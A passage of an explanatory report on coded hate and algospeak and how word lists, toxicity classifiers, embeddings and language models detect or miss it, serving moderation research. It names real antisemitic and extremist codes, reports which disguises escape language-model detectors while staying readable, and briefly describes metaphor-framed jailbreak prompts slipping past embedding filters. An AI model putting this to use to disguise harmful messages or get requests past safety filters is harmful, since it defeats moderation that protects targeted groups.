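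Extremists have a better reason to expect moderators to remove their posts, because much of what they want to say does break the rules. Codes also let them deny what they meant if other people object. In February 2026 a local politician for AfD, a German far-right party, shared a video on Instagram that asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood. A juice-box emoji appeared with the word "elite". The painter can be read as Hitler, the juice box is a code for Jews, and the blood-drinking elite comes from an antisemitic conspiracy theory. After a national outcry, the politician said she hadn't known that Hitler painted or what the emoji meant.

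*Hate in Small Portions* (2026), by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz, examines antisemitism in German and English TikTok posts. It was published by VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism. The researchers used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 posts from January 2025 to February 2026, and coded a weighted random sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% were ambiguous, meaning that they could be read as antisemitic through an allusion, a play on sounds or a number, but didn't state the antisemitic meaning. Because the researchers chose the hashtags for their likely relevance, these figures don't estimate how common antisemitism is on TikTok.

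The most prominent hashtag since autumn 2025 has been "#Agartha", the name of a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. The videos treat it as a joke, with AI-generated maps and Nazi flying saucers. Some show the number 271, which refers to the false claim that 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust. About six million died, and the smaller figure comes from a document that compiles death certificates from only some of the concentration camps. Viewers who don't know the reference see only a silly video with a number in it. The antisemitic meaning may also depend on the picture, sound and caption together, so a filter that checks each separately can miss it.

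Brodersen and Fielitz found that ambiguous posts tended to reach more people than explicit ones. The median explicit post had about 1,800 views, and a quarter of explicit posts had more than about 16,500. A quarter of ambiguous posts had more than 27,000, and a few had millions. They think the irony drives the trend, because people enjoy making jokes that outsiders can't follow.

That explanation may be right, but moderation could produce the same pattern. If TikTok removes explicit posts sooner, they have less time to collect views. The study also left out posts with 500 views or fewer, so it would have missed any that TikTok had effectively hidden. Only about 73 of the 2,446 posts (3%) were explicit, a small group to compare with the roughly 465 ambiguous ones.

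Outsiders can learn the codes from other commenters. In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments on one *Daily Mail* TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, which included a gesture that people argued about for months. By 26 January, the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four groups: praise for Musk, responses in other languages, "us against them" remarks, and far-right code in emojis, numbers and symbols. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes correctly.

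One video can't show how common this is, but the commenters' explanations work against the code's secrecy. In Henderson and McCready's model, a dog whistle benefits its user only while critics don't recognize it. Someone who explains a code in the comments on a video with 70 million views is also explaining it to critics and moderators. Perhaps these commenters cared more about gaining recruits than avoiding detection, or perhaps they didn't expect TikTok to act.

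### A model of the trade-off

When users disguise a message to get past moderators, their readers may not understand it either. Fillies and colleagues model this risk formally, starting from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation as a joint activity, in which speakers rely on what they and their listeners both know. Clark distinguishes the people a speaker addresses from bystanders who overhear, a role that moderation software plays in algospeak.

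Let *d* be the amount of disguise, here roughly the number of words changed in a sentence. The share of readers who still understand it, *U*, follows a logistic curve, which stays high at first, drops, and then levels off near zero:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers are lost, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. Fillies and colleagues call the halfway point, averaged over many messages, the Majority Understandable Modulation. A group with more shared knowledge has a larger β, so its members can disguise more and still understand one another. The chance of detection, *D*, follows a similar curve with its own halfway point. Someone who wants to be both understood and undetected should choose the *d* that makes U(d) × (1 − D(d)) as large as possible.

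This strategy works best when readers can still understand a post that automated moderation no longer detects. To test whether this happens, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised them as false. GPT-4o then picked out the six words that had most influenced its classification. A researcher disguised these one at a time, starting with the most influential, at five levels covering about 10% to 50% of the sentence. Using seven kinds of disguise at each level produced 700 sentences.

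Seven language models then classified whether each sentence contained misinformation and, as a separate task, tried to recover its original words. A recovered sentence counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

The paper analyses GPT-4o-mini in most detail. The table gives the number of disguised words at which each of its curves fell to half.

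| Kind of disguise | Detection | Word recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike respelling | 5.2 (outside the tested range) | never |
| Respelling that makes a non-word | never | never |

A code word here is an ordinary word given a new meaning. It took about 2.7 code words for half the sentences to escape detection, but the model recovered fewer than half of the original words beyond about 0.85 code words. That fraction is the point between zero and one code word where the recovery curve crosses the halfway mark. With a single code word, the model recovered the original only 40% of the time.

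Based on the fitted curves, code words appear nearly useless to an evader. A sentence with one code word has about a 7% chance of escaping detection and a 30% chance that a reader recovers the word (the measured rate was 40%). The chance of both is about 2%, roughly the same as for an undisguised sentence. A second code word raises the chance of escape to 26%, but hardly any readers then recover the words.

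The order was the same in all seven models. Recovery of code words fell to half between 0.5 and 1.2 words, and detection between 1.7 and 3.7. (The 3.7 is an appendix figure for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't match the 2.7 in the main results. Readers come out lost first with either number.)

Code words are the hardest disguise for readers, though, and the pattern doesn't hold for every disguise. When a respelling turned a word into another real word, detection by Claude, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok fell to half at between 3.0 and 3.7 changed words, while their word recovery never fell below half. An evader can therefore use these respellings to escape detection and still be understood, but only by disguising three or four of the most important words in a short sentence.

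Sound-alike and character-swap spellings, which Instagram users relied on to get past a list of banned tags in 2012, don't necessarily work against language models. They had little effect on most of the detectors. Fillies and colleagues attribute this to how familiar the substitutions are, such as "3" for "e".

### Were the readers really lost?

Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no human readers, and argue that the results still matter because language models already post and read on social media. But by their own theory, comprehension depends on shared knowledge, and the models shared none with the researcher who made up the disguises. In one of the paper's examples, a hamster emoji stands for "die", which nobody could be expected to know. Regular TikTok users already know "unalive", so they fully understand a sentence containing it. The experiment left out the period in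 which people learn a real code.

Recovering exact words is also harder than getting the gist. A reader who guesses "face covering" for a disguised "mask" has understood the sentence but could fail a test that requires 95% similarity. When sentences contained one code word, GPT-4o-mini usually failed to recover the word but still classified more than 90% of the sentences as misinformation, so much of the message was apparently still recognizable.

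Fillies and colleagues interpret this gap differently, suggesting that a model can flag an odd pattern without understanding it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because all 20 base sentences were false. Adding disguised *true* sentences would help, since a detector that reacts to oddness would flag them too, while one that understands the gist would let them through.

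The researcher disguised the words that had most influenced GPT-4o. That makes sense for an attack on GPT-4o, but it may make the text hard for people to understand, since those words probably carry much of the meaning. A person writing for an audience could leave one of them undisguised.

The Weibo experiment, the only human evidence here, found the opposite. Most readers understood nearly all the homophones, and the posts still stayed up longer. The two results are compatible because a homophone, unlike a code word, keeps the sound of the original word. Readers in the English experiment also understood sound-alike spellings well. The results differ mostly because of the detector, which matched keywords on Weibo.

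The finding that readers are lost first is therefore believable for new codes read by strangers, but it shouldn't be applied to codes the audience already knows. The model also assumes that the speaker wants to reach as many people as possible. This fits a sex educator on TikTok, but the makers of Agartha videos enjoy confusing outsiders, and members of a pro-eating-disorder community may be glad if their parents don't understand.

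Fillies and colleagues argue from this trade-off that moderators gain by pushing harmful speakers from loose paraphrase towards more fixed codes such as abbreviations, because the speakers must then spend time inventing a code and teaching it to their audience. The comments under the *Daily Mail* video suggest that the teaching can take speakers little effort, since supporters volunteer to do it. However, supporters explain the code in public, where moderators can read the explanation.

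## Why do word lists, toxicity scores and embeddings miss coded speech?

Large language models are expensive to run on every post or request, so moderators also use simpler detectors. A word list flags banned terms, a toxicity classifier scores how offensive a text seems, and an embedding filter measures how similar a text is to known harmful ones. Each misses coded speech for a different reason.

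### Word lists and patterns

Word-list software splits a post into words, converts them to lower case and checks each one against the list. An entry can also be a pattern that matches variants, such as "#proana" with any number of extra letters at the end. But the software only compares characters, so it can't identify which meaning of a word the writer intended.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, call it "hopeless" to ban an ordinary word that has acquired a coded meaning. Their examples include "pot", which can mean marijuana or a container, and "heater", which can mean a gun or a household appliance. Banning "coke" would remove two Reddit posts they quote, one complaining about coke dealers and one from a user who has never tried mixing coke with Sprite. Banning the phrase "coke dealers" would keep the Sprite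 post but miss a third user who was "interested in some coke".

People often do better than this without a list. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reader can usually tell that a word is being used as a euphemism, even without knowing what it stands for. For example, people buying ice for drinks don't normally discuss its purity, so a post about vendors selling impure "ice" must be about something else.

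Two papers disagree about how often a coded term's ordinary meaning interferes with detection. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* warns that most terms in its glossary have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. For instance, "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" are used as antisemitic codes, but people usually mean them literally. *Making FETCH! Happen* uses the same glossary but considers most dog whistles distinctive enough to find with patterns. That is plausible for a coinage like "cuckservative", but much less so for the glossary's political phrases.

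### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from examples, so nobody has to list the words. The best known is Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered for free. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Human annotators labelled comments from online forums, and Jigsaw used these to train large neural networks, which it then compressed into smaller, faster ones. Perspective gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic.

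Classifiers can start to miss coded speech when their training data is labelled. An annotator who doesn't know a code will probably mark it as harmless, and the classifier then learns to do the same. In Henderson and McCready's terms, it learns the uninformed listener's reading. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It reports that Jigsaw never documented who the tool's annotators were, so outsiders can't check how often they missed coded speech.

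Perspective scores a short text with no information about the speaker, the target or the conversation, so the same words always get the same score. It also reads only the first 501 characters.

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how coded terms affect toxicity scores. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and filled in the target group with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. The terms were racist, antisemitic and transphobic, and the process produced 7,665 sentences. Perspective scored each sentence for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. On all three scores, sentences with dog whistles averaged lower than those with ordinary names or slurs.

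The rest of each sentence stayed openly hostile, so only the change of term lowered the score. It's harder to say how far the lower scores were mistakes, because a hostile sentence about "bankers" is less likely to be an attack on Jewish people than one that names them. The experiment also had no sentences about an unrelated group, such as plumbers, for comparison. If the dog whistles had scored the same as that group, that would have shown that Perspective's scores didn't reflect the coded meanings at all.

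Perspective gave slurs lower toxicity scores on average than ordinary group names, and antisemitic slurs scored especially low. The scores varied a lot, though, and sentences with the N-word almost always scored higher than the same sentences with "Black people". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognised some of the other slurs as names for groups.

### Why the group's name matters so much

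An audit of five commercial moderation services supports that explanation. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as to Perspective. They masked words in misclassified posts and recorded how the score changed to estimate each word's contribution. Words such as "gay" and "jews" pushed harmless posts towards a hate label, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed hateful posts away from one.

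A classifier can easily learn from its training data to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. In HateXplain, one of the audit's four datasets, 85% of the sentences that contained the neutral group names under test carried a hate label. A classifier scores well on such data by relying on those names, but then does badly when a writer uses a dog whistle, an unfamiliar slur or no name at all.

Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate, compared with 20.9% in Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit. This gap probably overstates how much harder implicit hate is to detect. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and Perspective may have had an advantage on Civil Comments, since toxicity benchmarks usually share the labelling scheme behind Perspective's training data. On a dataset of real posts with implicit hate, Perspective missed 55%.

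Perspective also missed implicit hate partly because of the threshold the auditors used to count a sentence as flagged. When one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence were picked at random, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, and it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences. Implicit hate therefore often raised the score, but not enough to pass the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of it but also flagged more harmless sentences.

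The auditors also read a sample of 1,086 misses. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% to an indirect or unfamiliar name for the target. Altered spellings accounted for no more than 3%, though that figure depends on how many misspelt posts the datasets contained. It is consistent with Fillies and colleagues' finding that familiar respellings had little effect on language models.

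Toxicity is also the wrong thing to measure for some kinds of coded speech. Zhu and colleagues replaced plain drug terms with euphemisms in forum posts, and Perspective's average toxicity score fell from 0.209 to 0.178. The score was already low when the posts mentioned heroin or marijuana by name, because people can discuss buying drugs politely. The average fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexual terms and barely changed for weapons.

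### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service used in the dog whistle experiment, so nobody will be able to repeat the experiment after that. Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It won't help users move to a replacement.

An exact repeat was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public log of changes. It had good reason to retrain, since slurs and codes change. But in their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer labelled toxic. Mendelsohn and colleagues' 2023 scores may therefore not hold for later versions of Perspective. To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and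 colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets.

### Embeddings

An embedding filter is meant to work without exact word matches. Software such as word2vec (2013) analyzes a large body of text and gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. "Heroin" and "cocaine" appear in similar sentences, so they get similar lists. A moderator can start with a few known terms and search for other words with similar lists.

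The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It treats each list as an arrow, or vector, and compares the directions of two arrows, *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so only direction counts. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

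Real embeddings have a hundred or more numbers per word, but two are enough to show how a code gets lost. Let the first number stand for how much a word appears in talk about drinks, and the second for talk about drugs. "Methamphetamine" is then (0, 1). Suppose that 95% of the uses of "ice" on some platform refer to frozen water and 5% to methamphetamine. Treating the word's vector as an average over its uses, which is a simplification, gives (0.95, 0.05). Its similarity to "methamphetamine" is

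0.05 / √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.05

A filter that flagged every word with a similarity above 0.7 would never flag "ice", though one use in twenty is about drugs. The similarity would exceed 0.7 only if nearly half of all uses were coded. On a forum where 60% of the uses are coded, the vector is (0.4, 0.6) and the similarity is 0.83. Static embeddings, which give each word only one vector, therefore do better on a specialist forum than on a general platform. They also work well for slang with a single meaning, such as "ammo" for bullets.

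Contextual embeddings keep a word's rare uses from disappearing into an average. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, use the whole sentence to compute a new vector for a word each time it appears. In the sentence about impure ice, the word might get the vector (0.2, 0.9), which has a similarity of 0.98 to "methamphetamine", while "ice" in a drinks recipe stays near (1, 0). But as Zhu and colleagues explain, "ice" now has thousands of vectors, so two words no longer have a single similarity score, and older methods that depend on one stop working.

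But context here means only the surrounding text. If a historian and an anti-abortion campaigner write the same sentence condemning the Dred Scott ruling, both get the same embedding. A listener who knows the audience can start from an estimate of what share of it belongs to the group, as in the worked example with Bayes' rule, but the embedding doesn't include that estimate.

It also has no information about the date unless a developer supplies it. "Jogger" became a racist code word in 2020, after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. A model whose training text ended in 2019 would have learned only the ordinary meaning. Developers could add the date, the author's earlier posts or the name of the forum to the input, and the 2026 review recommends that any successor to Perspective accept the context it needs.

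### Finding new codes automatically

Embeddings can also help moderators discover codes that aren't on any list. In *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, Magu and Luo (2018) used the weakness of static embeddings to find code words from Operation Google, a campaign that began on 4chan in 2016 after Google announced automated moderation tools. Participants replaced the names of groups they hated with innocent words, often the names of technology companies, such as "skypes" for Jews.

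In an embedding trained on news articles, "Google" is far from the words that usually surround it in a hateful tweet. Magu and Luo used this kind of mismatch to look for code words. They hand-picked 850 tweets that used "skypes" hatefully, kept the nouns, and discarded negative words and words that were too general or too specific to serve as codes. They linked words that appeared in the same tweet and weighted each link by how far apart the two words were in the embedding. They then ranked every word by its connections to other well-connected words.

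The method ranked the seven codes that had vectors an average of 121 places higher than a simple frequency ranking did, according to the published table (the text gives 134). "Google" rose from tenth to first, but "butterfly", a code for gay people, rose only from 459th to 215th. A further step picked out a tight cluster of ten words, six of which belonged to five of the codes. Three other codes, including "fishbucket", had no vector in the news embedding, so the method could not have found them.

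A person had already done much of the work by choosing the 850 tweets, and the method needs one known code to start from. Still, checking ten words is much easier for a moderator than checking a thousand.

Zhu and colleagues used contextual models and started from plain terms. Their method takes a sentence that contains a word such as "heroin", hides the word and has BERT predict it. Some sentences, such as "Why is it so hard to find ___?", could be about jobs, gold or a person, so the method keeps a sentence only if a known drug name is among BERT's top five predictions. It then adds up the probability BERT gives each possible word across the remaining sentences. The words with the highest totals become the candidate code words.

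The researchers tested this on posts about drugs, weapons and sex, including 1.27 million from drug and dark-web forums on Reddit. They checked the candidates against published slang lists, such as one from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The table gives the share of each method's top 50 candidates that appeared on the lists.

| Method | Drugs | Weapons | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 8% | 18% | 8% |
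| Magu and Luo | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 46% | 32% | 28% |

The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the lists are incomplete. When the researchers examined ten of the drug candidates that had counted as errors, five were genuine. Identifying which drug a euphemism meant was harder. The method's first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a random guess among the 33 drugs.

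It did much worse on hate speech, where it produced many false matches for racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues think this is because drug slang has a specific meaning, whereas people in their hate speech data used slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swearwords. They also acknowledge that the drug users may not have been trying to hide anything; "pot" may have been their usual word for the drug.

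### The FETCH! benchmark

*Making FETCH! Happen* tested these methods on a harder task. Each system got a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had to find the rest. The easiest collection was 16,000 Reddit posts, all of which contained a dog whistle, according to GPT-4. The others were about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and 7 million from Twitter.

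Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine precision (the share of a system's suggestions that were correct) with recall (the share of the hidden dog whistles it found). Precision counts for more, to reduce the work of the person who has to check the suggestions.

| System | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| EarShot, keyword version | 14.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
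| EarShot, language-model version | 23.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

These results are very poor, and they still overstate how well the systems would work in practice, because the table uses each system's best settings for each collection. A moderator would have to choose the settings without knowing the answers.

EarShot, built by the same team as the benchmark, embeds whole posts instead of words. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the nearest neighbour. One version asks a language model to list any dog whistles in those neighbours. On Twitter, this version found 60% of the hidden terms, but fewer than one in a hundred of its suggestions were correct.

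The other version first filters the posts with a hate speech classifier or a language model, then extracts keywords. Its best setup on Gab used a classifier, which kept mainly overtly hateful posts, so EarShot returned slurs while plain word2vec found subtler terms.

The fill-in-the-gap method fell from 46% correct on drugs to almost nothing here. The benchmark paper attributes this to vocabulary, because BERT-type models fill a gap with a single item from a fixed list and so can't propose a phrase. But a related system that does handle phrases scored no better than 2.0. The benchmark tests also used ready-made models for social media text, whereas Zhu and colleagues had trained theirs further on the forums they were studying. The target terms differ too. The words that can follow "addicted to" have something in common, while the glossary mixes policies, emojis, surnames and names for groups,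 which don't fit the same gaps. I suspect this last difference matters most, but the benchmark doesn't separate the causes.

All the systems missed emojis, partly because the models split them up badly. The systems also missed ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and had more trouble finding recent codes such as "jogger" than old ones. Some of these apparent misses may be correct decisions, because the researchers picked out the Twitter posts with dog whistles by matching patterns, which could count a tweet about interest rates as coded. A system that correctly ignored "Federal Reserve" in such a tweet would be scored as having missed a dog whistle.

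### Embedding filters for AI prompts

Developers can apply the same technique to requests. The filter embeds the whole prompt, then either checks whether it lies near known harmful prompts or uses a small classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the embedding mostly reflects vocabulary and style, the filter can miss figurative requests, because a harmful request written as a fable will lie near other fables.

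Research on image generators provides some evidence of this. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) finds that metaphorical prompts do not closely match the embedding patterns typical of sensitive content. In the chatbot examples in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), adding or removing purely figurative language did not change whether the answer was safe, but those examples test the chatbot's own answer, not an embedding filter.

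*MetaDefense* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with embeddings from a large language model. A simple classifier using these embeddings caught nearly all harmful requests placed inside jailbreak templates, including three templates it had not seen in training. But a template only adds text around a request, so the classifier can still find the request itself, whereas the fable about the fox and the henhouse never mentions an email account.

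## Can language models recognise coded speech?

Language models learn from vast amounts of text and interpret each word in context, so they may catch codes that simpler detectors miss. Researchers have tested them on three tasks. The first is explaining a known code, for example that "soy" can be an insult for liberal men whom the speaker considers effeminate. The second is telling coded from literal use, such as flagging a remark about someone's "soy face" but not a recipe with soy milk. The third and hardest is identifying a code that nobody has listed. Researchers may call any of these tasks "detection", but a model can do well at one and badly at another.

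### Explaining a known code

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, to list dog whistles. Its answers covered 45% of their glossary, including 69.4% of the formal terms but only 12.9% of the informal ones that began online. When they gave GPT-3 a term and asked for its covert meaning, it was right between 8.5% and 54.3% of the time, depending on the prompt, and did better when the prompt defined "dog whistle".

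Books and newspapers have discussed the political terms for decades, while people mostly use the online terms without explaining them. GPT-3 had to produce the terms from memory, so this difference probably accounts for much of the gap between the two groups.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested later models on terms in context. They collected 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle from the glossary. Half of the other 50 used a listed word innocently. The models had to decide whether each sentence contained a dog whistle, pick it out and define it. For comparison, 62 paid crowd workers answered the same questions by choosing from lists of seven options. The table gives the accuracy for each step.

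| | Is there one? | Which term? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 67% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-4, with examples in the prompt | 87% | 71% | 67% |
| Google's Gemini, with examples in the prompt | 87% | 76% | 74% |

The first column overstates the models' ability. They sometimes answered correctly that a sentence contained a dog whistle, but then picked out a different word that was provocative but not coded. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it looks, because most crowd workers are uninformed listeners, in Henderson and McCready's terms, and Kruk and colleagues didn't test experts or members of the groups that use the codes.

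*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) examined the vocabulary of two extremist forums: Stormfront, which is white supremacist, and Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to define 300 terms from each forum, and experts judged the answers. Given only the term and a general description of in-group language, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. When the prompt also included the forum's name, an explanation of its ideology and ten posts containing the term, the model defined 90.3% correctly. Most of that improvement came from the posts.

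Llama 3.3 reached 73.5% on Stormfront's terms with ten posts, little better than with one. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. For example, members sign off with "KLASP" ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle"), and seeing more posts that end with it would not show a model what the letters stand for.

Some of the errors would matter a great deal to a moderator. In one Incels post, Llama 3.3 interpreted "roping", the forum's word for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. It also interpreted "going ER" as extreme emotional distress. The phrase refers to the misogynist killer Elliot Rodger and means committing mass murder of women.

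### Telling coded from literal use

A moderator who has a glossary can put a term's definition in the prompt, so the model only has to determine whether a post uses the term that way. Kruk and colleagues tested this with 124 sentences containing 13 dog whistles. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and up to ten sentences to classify. They repeated each prompt several times and kept only the labels that never changed. Up to 96% of the sentences that GPT-4 consistently labelled as coded were in fact coded. This method lowered recall because it discarded coded sentences that received inconsistent labels.

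They then searched Reddit comments and a century of US Congressional speeches for the glossary's terms, which produced about 7 million matches. GPT-4 classified a random 100,000 of these three times each and consistently labelled 16,550 as coded, about one in six. The true share is probably higher, since the method discards doubtful cases. The result still supports Mendelsohn and colleagues' warning that searching for the words alone will collect many literal uses.

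The researchers checked 400 of the 16,550 examples by hand and found a precision of 85.3%, well below the figure for the test sentences. The test set contained only sentences on which two annotators had agreed, so it left out the hardest cases. Some apparent errors were also coded meanings that the glossary had missed. For example, the glossary defines "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, but some Reddit users apply the word to liberals who support LGBTQ+ rights. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%.

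Most of the remaining errors involved speakers discussing a coded meaning rather than using it. In 2001, the congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned of fears in the Muslim world that the US would turn its "terrorist campaign" into a war against Islam. GPT-4 grouped her speech with those that used "terrorist" to cast suspicion on Muslims, although she was objecting to that association.

The same confusion appears in tests on antisemitism. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, ran eight open models on 11,315 tweets, of which human annotators had labelled 17% antisemitic. The tweets include open as well as coded hostility. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

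F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Labelling every tweet antisemitic would score about 0.29. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.66 when it worked through a checklist and the researchers took the majority answer from 30 runs. One of the most useful items on the checklist was whether a tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.

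Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. A quarter were quotations or news reports, and another 28% involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes. In one, the writer sarcastically mocked the belief that George Soros controls all Jews, and every model labelled it antisemitic. As a word list would, the models also flagged a misspelling of "likes" that happened to form a slur, and the name of the baseball player Kiké Hernández. Some of the other errors arose because the models were given only the text, while the annotators could also look at images, links and replies.

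GPT-4o scored a higher F1, 0.85, in *A home for hate*, a report on the website of the British media regulator Ofcom. But GPT-4o labelled different posts, so the two scores can't be used to rank the models.

Defining categories in the prompt can help models classify rhetoric in particular. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 4,410 reports of antisemitic incidents at American universities by type. When the prompt defined each type, the F1 score for types based on rhetoric, such as conspiracy theories about Jewish power, rose from 0.56 to 0.67. The score for types based on actions, such as damaging property, fell slightly. But monitoring staff had written these reports after recognising the antisemitism themselves, so GPT-4o had less to decode than it would in an original post.

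A prompt can also give a model a more general hint by explaining how codes work. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides implicit hate speech into six types: irony, metaphor, pun, abbreviation, idiom and argot (a group's private vocabulary). The types are hard to apply. Three people who sorted 200 posts agreed only moderately (0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then added the types' names, explanations or examples to prompts for three small models. On Chinese posts, every combination lowered the F1 scores of two of the three models. Results on English posts were mixed, with some large gains from very low starting scores.

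Wei and colleagues found that the extra information could make a model flag harmless posts merely because they contained an abbreviation, such as the Chinese equivalent of "LOL".

Training a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model worked better than asking the model a question. On the Chinese posts, the larger Llama 2 model scored 0.66 when asked directly, while a classifier that used its internal numbers scored 0.77. Adding information about the types raised this to 0.81 in the best of 21 set-ups. The classifier had an advantage, though, because it learned from thousands of labelled posts in the same collection.

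Safety training can interfere with this work. In Patel and colleagues' tests, one of Google's Gemma models gave no usable answer for 15% of posts, either because it refused or because it didn't give a clear yes or no. Kruk and colleagues found that Gemini's interface blocked some answers about words such as "groomers", even after they had turned off its filters for harassment and harm.

### Noticing an unlisted code

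The tests with definitions in the prompt require somebody to have already discovered the code. EarShot's poor results on Twitter, described in the previous section, show how much harder it is to find coded language without those definitions.

De Kock and colleagues first used a statistical method to find words whose patterns of use, across members and over time, suggested that they belonged to the vocabulary of one of two forums, Incels and Stormfront. Experts then checked the 3,050 highest-ranked words from each forum and confirmed 1,401 for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 judged the same words and scored an F1 of 0.80 on Incels and 0.64 on Stormfront.

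Many of the Incels words are easy to spot because members build them from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the score fell to 0.71. Showing the models example posts mostly raised recall but lowered precision. The prompt named the forum the posts came from, which may have encouraged the models to treat any unusual word as part of the forum's code.

In a separate test, the models had to pick out all the in-group language in a post, and they performed about as well. This task is closer to what a moderator needs, but the scoring was lenient. Each post had one target word, and the researchers checked only whether the model treated that word correctly, so a model could also flag harmless words in the same post without lowering its score.

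Chinese sound-alike substitutions are a good test of whether models can notice disguised wording, because users can improvise new substitutions. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Half were offensive, including one that literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds close to "This idiot has gone crazy". The other half contained similar substitutions made as jokes or typing errors.

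The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored an F1 of 0.67. GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments but flagged only six of the 250 harmless ones. It was therefore taking the comments literally rather than reacting to odd wording, which would have led it to flag both kinds.

Sound-alikes seem to evade detection better when they look like ordinary writing. In English, "fone" for "phone" is plainly a misspelling, and Fillies and colleagues found that sound-alike respellings hardly affected most of the detectors they tested. In Chinese, replacing a character with a sound-alike can produce an ordinary sentence. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, scored only 0.57 on comments with replaced characters, compared with 0.89 when users had written the offensive words in Latin letters.

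Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score from 0.60 to 0.53. For the comment about the building, it described the literal sentence as ordinary and free of personal attacks, then added that it had found no offensive homophones. Adding a version of each comment in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, raised the score to 0.65. The model caught 16 more offensive comments but produced three more false positives. The pinyin supplied the pronunciation, so the model no longer had to infer it.

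### Ten chatbots and a would-be attacker

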